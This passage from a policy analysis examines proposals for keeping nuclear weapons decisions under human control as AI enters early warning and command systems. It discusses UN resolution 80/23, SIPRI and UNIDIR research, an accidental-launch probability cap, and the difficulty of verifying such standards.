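Some non-nuclear states have a more basic objection to these promises. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use seems to imply that they may decide in favour of it. The 2022 wording makes this worse by referring to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, which sounds like a right of each nuclear-armed state. Members of the ban treaty hold that no government has such a right, and that discussing how to exercise it concedes too much. Human control also does not prevent nuclear use, since people were fully in control when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

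This objection reportedly helped to remove the 2022 promise from an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The first version, which the United States proposed in February 2023, included the promise almost word for word, but the version that other governments endorsed that November did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States gained support for its principles on other military uses of AI, but gave up a chance to have many more governments endorse the broadest of the nuclear promises. The promise reappeared in the REAIM Blueprint the following year.

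The French, British and American explanation of October 2025 shows why the worry persists. The three governments repeated their promise of human control and said that nuclear weapons should "only serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war". They had declined to support several other resolutions partly because these implied that any nuclear use would devastate all mankind. In other words, they wanted to leave open the possibility of a nuclear strike with smaller consequences. A critic could reasonably take the whole statement to mean that nuclear use is sometimes defensible as long as people control it.

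Supporters of the resolution reply that reducing a danger does not imply approval of whatever creates it. Similarly, the law of armed conflict requires an aggressor to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, without making the aggression lawful. A state can likewise oppose any use of nuclear weapons and still insist that machines should not launch them.

Zimbabwe's delegate made this reply explicitly when explaining his country's vote for resolution 80/23. He said Zimbabwe voted for it as a demand that nuclear weapons remain under human control until states eliminate them, and "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Each of the resolution's three paragraphs on human control contains the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble adds that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament. None of the operative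 paragraphs refers to "sovereign decisions".

The reply rebuts the charge of approval when a text includes wording like this. It does less to answer a related worry, that governments will promise human control as an easy substitute for changes that require them to give something up. Iran's delegate, who voted for the resolution, warned that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament. A government can promise that humans will always decide while keeping all its missiles and giving its leader no more time to make the decision, and a disclaimer in a UN resolution can't prevent that. The remedy is to ask governments for more than a promise. The resolution did so by calling on them to publish how they put the principle into practice, but none of the states it was addressing voted for it.

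The members of the ban treaty have since repeated the call. Their first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in a video message that total elimination was the only guarantee against nuclear use. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, but 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 others came as observers.

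On 4 December the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. In the same declaration they called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "imperative". These governments have more reason than any others to avoid appearing to accept nuclear use, but they evidently concluded that demanding human control would not give that impression.

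Their declaration also warned about AI in "early warning systems", which resolution 80/23 had left out. It therefore covered cases where a person gives the order but software has misinformed them.

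## What SIPRI and UNIDIR conclude, and the nuclear-specific standards proposed

Governments that want to turn the demand for human control into rules can draw on research on governing military AI by SIPRI and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. SIPRI has said much more about nuclear weapons than UNIDIR has. Several other organisations have proposed standards specifically for nuclear forces.

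### SIPRI: borrowed measures and separate talks

In a March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues surveyed five international documents on military AI: a Chinese position paper, the outcomes of two REAIM summits, the American-led political declaration and a General Assembly resolution. They sorted the proposed measures into four kinds and considered how each might apply to nuclear forces.

| Kind of measure | What the documents propose | Difficulty with nuclear forces |
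|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Talks that include companies and experts; red lines, such as obeying international law | Few outsiders know how nuclear systems work, so they can contribute less |
| Responsibility | Human accountability, oversight by senior officials, training | States authorise nuclear use in different ways |
| Safety | Continuous testing and monitoring, reliable data | Governments would have to do nearly all of this alone and in secret |
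| Security | Protection against hacking; keeping military AI away from terrorists | Export controls cover some of the technology, but software is hard to stop at a border |

The responsibility measures seem the easiest to adapt. The American-led declaration calls for training the people who operate military AI and those who approve its use. A government could extend this training to leaders by teaching a president in peacetime how warning software tends to fail.

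Safety measures are harder to share. In civil nuclear power, states follow international standards and review one another's practices, which Su and colleagues consider a possible model. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what nuclear-armed states can share about their weapons, so any audit of the data behind a warning program would involve only one government, or at most close allies such as Britain and the United States.

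Su and colleagues propose a two-tier approach, modelled on proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. All nuclear-armed states would promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. They would also add rules for particular systems and update them as the technology changed. This makes sense because a rule for command software may not suit a radar or a missile, and a limit based on a model's technical characteristics could soon be out of date.

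They also explain that the "human in the loop" became the starting point because it addresses unintended nuclear use without requiring governments to change their weapons or strategies. They expect any multilateral rules in the near future will have to do the same. If they are right, governments will accept rules about software long before accepting changes to their forces that would give leaders more time.

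In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues examine the debate on human control. They find that accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene could be relevant to nuclear forces, but that applying them remains contentious, which they attribute mainly to politics. Some governments want the advantages of AI, others have said little about its use in nuclear forces, and some non-nuclear states worry about legitimising nuclear use.

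Su and colleagues suggest that states could discuss human control of nuclear weapons separately from the autonomous weapons process, concentrating on specific functions and systems. This would avoid the deadlock in the CCW. But separate talks might neglect conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Such an attack can leave a leader with less information in a nuclear crisis, even if no nuclear system uses AI.

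The two SIPRI publications differ on where states should discuss AI and nuclear weapons, though the difference is largely one of timing. In March, Su and colleagues wrote that a standalone forum on the subject could ultimately be valuable. By October they thought one unrealistic, because relations between nuclear-armed states were poor and their levels of technology were very different. They preferred existing meetings, such as the REAIM summits, which might later lead to a UN body.

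Progress in existing forums has been slow since then. No nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, for the third time in a row, according to Wired-Gov's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Informal meetings continue, and Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes a July consultation at which 20 specialists discussed subjects including early warning and command.

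### UNIDIR: one process for all military AI

UNIDIR's main work on the subject is much broader. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) cover everything from logistics to drones and say they do not intend to analyse any particular system in depth. Persi Paoli and colleagues also submitted an almost identical text to the UN under the same title, so the two documents count as one piece of analysis.

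In a short passage on nuclear weapons, Persi Paoli and colleagues note that most of the debate concerns NC3, and that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of AI's effects there "speculative to a degree". They observe growing pressure on nuclear-armed states to exclude AI from NC3 or limit its use, and add that several of these states say they have no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making. These statements are hard to reconcile with American plans to use AI to speed up human decisions, unless "decision-making" means only the final choice to launch.

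Their recommendations concern military AI in general. They want a UN process in which states would agree on core principles and confidence-building measures. They also want national reviews that every AI project must pass before deployment. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that works well in one setting, such as desert, may not work in another, such as snow. The same applies to nuclear warning software that has only run in peacetime.

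UNIDIR also held an online briefing on 10 February 2026, before the review conference. The stated subject of UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) is AI's implications for the treaty's three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States could discuss human control as part of reducing nuclear risks, though it is not one of the pillars.

John Borrie, then at UNIDIR, wrote a chapter for a 2019 SIPRI volume on Cold War lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues cite it in their October report as warning that more automation in early warning and command could increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear use.

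Neither institute lists reasons why standards for autonomous weapons might not fit nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues discuss the four main differences, but mostly as sources of risk. They say that nuclear crises have been too rare to provide much training data, that leaders may have very little time, and that false warnings could cause escalation. The fourth difference is that national authorities decide in different ways, and it is the only one they directly say makes human control harder to define.

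UNIDIR's passage on nuclear weapons mentions none of the four. Elsewhere in the submission, writing about military AI in general, Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that opposing systems could react to each other in microseconds and intensify a crisis before commanders could intervene. In a nuclear crisis, this might happen first among drones or in cyberspace and leave leaders facing a nuclear decision much sooner than they expected.

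The institutes' recommendations differ most on scope. A broad UN process would cover conventional systems that could start a nuclear crisis, which narrower nuclear talks might miss. But nuclear-armed states are unlikely to discuss their command systems in detail in front of all UN members. States could pursue both, using the broad process for general principles and smaller talks for particular nuclear systems.

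### Control function by function

Su and colleagues call for clarity on what human oversight means for each nuclear function, which could give smaller talks something specific to discuss. The idea resembles the ICRC's focus on a weapon's critical functions, but the list for nuclear weapons has to include work done before anyone gives an order.

Different functions need different rules, as one of Su and colleagues' own suggestions shows. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, technology companies promised a kind of kill switch for AI models whose risks became intolerable, and Su and colleagues think a similar mechanism could serve as a fail-safe for nuclear systems. It could stop an attack by an underwater vehicle. But switching off warning software in a crisis could leave the crew unable to detect an attack, unless an older system was still running beside it.

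States have not yet agreed on requirements for each function. The table gives an illustration of what they might be.

| Function | What human control could require | How a reviewer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Crews can examine a detection that the software has dismissed | Run exercises in which the software is deliberately wrong |
| Judging another government's intentions | Analysts can explain where they disagree with the software | Compare past assessments with what happened |
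| Preparing strike plans | Planners and lawyers approve each target the software proposes | Insert unlawful targets and see whether anyone rejects them |
| Sending the order | The software can carry an order but cannot create or alter one | Have a test team try to insert a false order |
| Delivering the weapon | The vehicle cannot choose a new target | Inspect the software and run trials without a warhead |

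Requirements like these would be much harder to satisfy on paper alone than a general promise. To pass the first test, a government would need an officer who catches the mistake, not just one placed in front of a screen. Su and colleagues also suggest that regulators could set stricter requirements for riskier systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian uses.

The main weakness is that errors can arise between functions. Suppose warning software reports a doubtful detection, and intelligence software therefore raises its estimate of the probability that the other government is hostile. If the warning software then uses that higher estimate to reclassify the detection as an attack, the two programs have counted the same detection twice. Each program might pass its own test, so reviewers would also have to test them together.

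### Red lines for kinds of AI and for uses

Governments could also agree on things that AI must never do. In their March paper, Su and colleagues propose a two-tier approach whose more specific tier sets technical red lines for AI in particular command or delivery systems. The model for banning some systems outright comes from the autonomous weapons talks. A nuclear ban would also cover software that fires no weapon itself but could still cause a launch.

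A red line that excludes a kind of AI, such as a ban on large language models in early warning, is easy to state. Saltini and Pan (2024) object in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that excluding certain types of advanced AI would not guarantee a low risk of accidental launch, and that fixed rules can't keep up with new ways for systems to fail. A state could also obey the ban but rely on older software that made more mistakes.

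Red lines for uses should last longer because they don't depend on the type of software. A rule that "no software may recommend a nuclear launch" would apply to both a language model and a program with written rules. Borderline cases are harder. A program that ranks six strike options by expected damage does not formally recommend any of them, but a leader with five minutes to decide may well choose the top one. A workable rule would therefore have to cover ranking and filtering as well.

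In October, Su and colleagues suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable near-term goal. They thought it might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. But a ban that broad would also cover many conventional weapons that governments have refused to restrict in the CCW. A narrower ban on putting nuclear warheads on vehicles that select their own targets would be easier to agree on, but also easier to evade. Russia might find even that difficult to accept if Poseidon can choose its own target.

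Su and colleagues also discuss limits on conduct, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between Soviet and American ships and aircraft. Nuclear-armed states might, for example, agree to keep underwater drones away from one another's missile submarines. Conduct is often easier to observe than software, but less so underwater. A submarine's crew might not notice a drone following them, and their government might not want to complain, because a complaint would reveal where the submarine had been.

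### A cap on the probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan want governments to judge a nuclear command system by its results. They propose that each state keep the probability of an accidental launch below an agreed limit, such as 1 in 10 million per year, whatever mix of people and software its command system uses.

They take the idea from civil nuclear safety. Early American regulations mostly prescribed safety features, such as backup systems, without explicitly considering how likely a given accident was. From 1975, analysts mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated their probabilities. By 1986 regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates this approach with a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet by whatever mechanism the maker prefers.

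For nuclear command, analysts would draw an "event tree". It starts with something going wrong, such as an AI system producing false threat data, and branches according to whether each safeguard catches the error. Multiplying the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails gives the risk from that starting event. Analysts would then add the risks from all starting events and compare the total with the limit.

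The next table works through one branch with invented numbers and adds the leader's decision as a final step. The middle column assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and the right-hand column assumes that one failure makes the next more likely.

| Step | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| False threat data appear in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The backup system misses the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
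| The operators miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| **Risk per year** | **1 in 10,000,000** | **1 in 100,000** |

Failures could well be linked in this way. Operators who know that the backup system has found nothing wrong will be less suspicious, and a leader who hears that two computers and a trained crew agree has less reason to doubt the warning. These links make the risk a hundred times greater without any change to the equipment. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods are weak at assessing human and organisational failures, which is a serious limitation when people provide two of the three safeguards.

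Analysts can also include only the starting events they think of. Before 1979, they would have needed to imagine a technician loading a training tape into the live warning system.

The record of civil power reactors is another reason to be cautious. By the mid-2020s the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and four of them, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had had large releases of radioactive material. That is about one per 5,000 years of operation, or 200 times the American benchmark. None of the four was in the United States, so they do not disprove the American estimates, but the Fukushima reactors were of an American design. Nuclear warning systems have much less operating experience against which to check such estimates. Demonstrating Saltini and Pan's limit from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

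If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the chance of at least one accidental launch over a century would be about 1 in 11,000. Saltini and Pan derive the limit from the broader goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, but the two can conflict. If the existing system had a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year and new software halved it, the software would meet the broader goal, but the risk would still be far over the limit.

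The proposal nevertheless has one important advantage over a promise of human control. A president who launches because of a false warning may have kept the promise, but Saltini and Pan would still count the launch as an accident in their calculation. They keep the concern with reliability from the autonomous weapons talks and treat human oversight as one safeguard among several. However, a limit on accidents could not replace the promise, because a fully automatic system might meet the limit. Many people would object to such a system on principle, even if it never made a mistake.

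Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. In practice, their method is probably most useful for comparing designs. Analysts who cannot say whether a system's risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000 may still be able to show that a separate radar display would reduce it more than faster software would.

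### Dangers that combine

The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, has designed a self-assessment for governments. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, explain that most studies examine one technology at a time and so miss how technologies interact. Their framework covers six: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies.

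A government would use the framework to identify risks to its own command system and choose "guardrails" against them. Bianco and Paul sort the risks by where they arise:

- **In the technology.** For example, decision-support software might give a wrong answer with high confidence.
- **In its use.** Operators might rely on software for so long that they lose the skills to work without it, and then be helpless when a cyberattack disables it.
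- **Between states.** Fabricated videos and unreliable warnings might leave governments unable to trust what they learn about one another.

Automation bias and poor training are familiar from the autonomous weapons debate, but the framework also considers how risks combine. Suppose hackers disrupt a warning satellite while a fabricated video shows the enemy's president announcing an attack. An officer might not be fooled by either one alone, but together they could seem to confirm each other. Reviewing only the AI in the command system would probably miss this danger, because the video would reach the leader by another route.

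Covering six technologies also makes the exercise more speculative. Bianco and Paul suggest, for instance, that quantum computers might run 100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers. They offer large gains only on certain kinds of problem, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a command system would work. A government with limited time should start with the combinations an adversary could already attempt.

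The main objection is that governments would be assessing themselves. Self-assessment can help officials who want to find problems, but a ministry that has just paid for a new system has reasons not to look hard for them. Bianco and Paul suggest that the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes disarmament, could study which of the risks belong in "fail-safe reviews", in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own safeguards. A shared list would at least make it harder for a government to leave out risks it would rather not examine.

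### A second source and a gap before launch

The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) reports on a Geneva meeting of experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. They discussed three principles: human control over all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of AI outputs; explainability, meaning that operators can understand how the software produces its results; and adherence to international humanitarian law. All three come from the wider debate on military AI. The participants attended as experts, so the principles do not bind their governments.

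The roundtable's most useful addition is to require a second source of information wherever a state uses probabilistic AI to detect threats. This would preserve the logic of using both satellites and radar, provided the sources were independent. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, also recommends research into backup algorithms that do the same task but learn from different data. These would help if one algorithm had learned something false, but not if both received data from the same faulty satellite.

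The framework also calls for an air gap, meaning physical separation with no network connection, between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. This is a strong safeguard against software launching weapons by itself and against a hacker reaching the launch system through the warning system. It does not protect against a false warning that a person believes, because that person can still act on it.

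Explainability would help only if crews could check the explanation in the time available. An explanation that identifies the sensor and the time of the signal gives them something to verify, but a statement that the software recognised "a pattern consistent with a missile launch" gives them almost nothing. The framework's humanitarian law principle rules out targeting civilians, cultural centres and non-military infrastructure, but that list alone would not rule out an attack on a missile base that destroyed a nearby city.

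Another proposal is for states to promise not to use AI to manipulate data in one another's nuclear command systems, and not to launch cyberattacks on those systems or on crisis communications. Human control in one country thus depends partly on its adversary's restraint. This proposal has no close equivalent in the autonomous weapons debate. A commander in a conventional war wants the enemy to be confused and out of contact with his weapons, but in a nuclear crisis each side is safer if the other's leader has accurate information and can still call off an attack.

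The draft also prohibits using AI to gain unauthorised access to another state's nuclear capabilities. Governments would find this promise hard to make because it could rule out some spying. An intruder who can read the data in a command system may also be able to change it, so the victim could not easily tell espionage from preparations for sabotage. States would give up less intelligence under a narrower ban on altering data, so they might find it more acceptable, though it would still be difficult to enforce.

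### Checking standards that nobody may see

Secrecy makes all of these standards hard to verify. Software leaves few outward signs, so inspectors could not tell from looking at a missile or a radar how much AI was involved or what role people played. In their March paper, Su and colleagues conclude that the access needed for verification is "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes". The roundtable's participants set aside transparency as a principle because they thought robust verification impractical in the short term.

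| Standard | Who might be able to check it | What outsiders would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Control function by function | Auditors with security clearance, perhaps from a close ally | Whether crews behave in a crisis as they do in exercises |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear vehicles | Foreign inspectors could confirm that a vehicle exists | Whether its software can choose a target |
| Cap on accidental launch | Cleared auditors with access to failure records | Whether the assumptions behind the number are reasonable |
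| European Leadership Network self-assessment | The government itself | What it found and whether it acted on it |
| Second source of warning | Cleared auditors; outsiders can see some radars and satellites | How the state combines their data |
| Ban on attacking command systems | The victim, if it detects the intrusion | Who was responsible |

Saltini and Pan argue that a broad safety goal is more practical than prescriptive rules, partly because such rules are hard to verify. But a probability would be no easier for outsiders to check, since they would need to know how the system works, how often its parts fail and what the analysts assumed about the people involved. A former officer could at least contradict a claim that two people must approve every warning.

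Su and colleagues mention the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification as a possible source of lessons. The United States launched it in 2014, and its members include states with and without nuclear weapons. Its experience may help governments build confidence while protecting secrets, but warning software is harder to verify than a warhead, which inspectors can count and seal, because a government could replace the software an hour after the inspectors left.

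How much verification matters depends on what a standard requires a government to give up. A state that secretly exceeds a warhead limit gains an advantage over a rival that complies. But adding a second source of warning makes a state safer from its own mistakes whatever its rival does, so governments could adopt such measures without verification. They would want more assurance before giving up software that let them respond faster, because they might fear that the other side had kept it.

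Domestic auditors could do much of the checking of measures that a state adopts for its own safety. The Future of Life Institute's framework calls for regular national inspections and audits. In the United States, GAO reported publicly on the failings of NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Auditors today could likewise publish their general findings and keep the technical details secret. This would work only in countries where auditors can criticise the military, and foreign governments would still have to decide whether to believe them.
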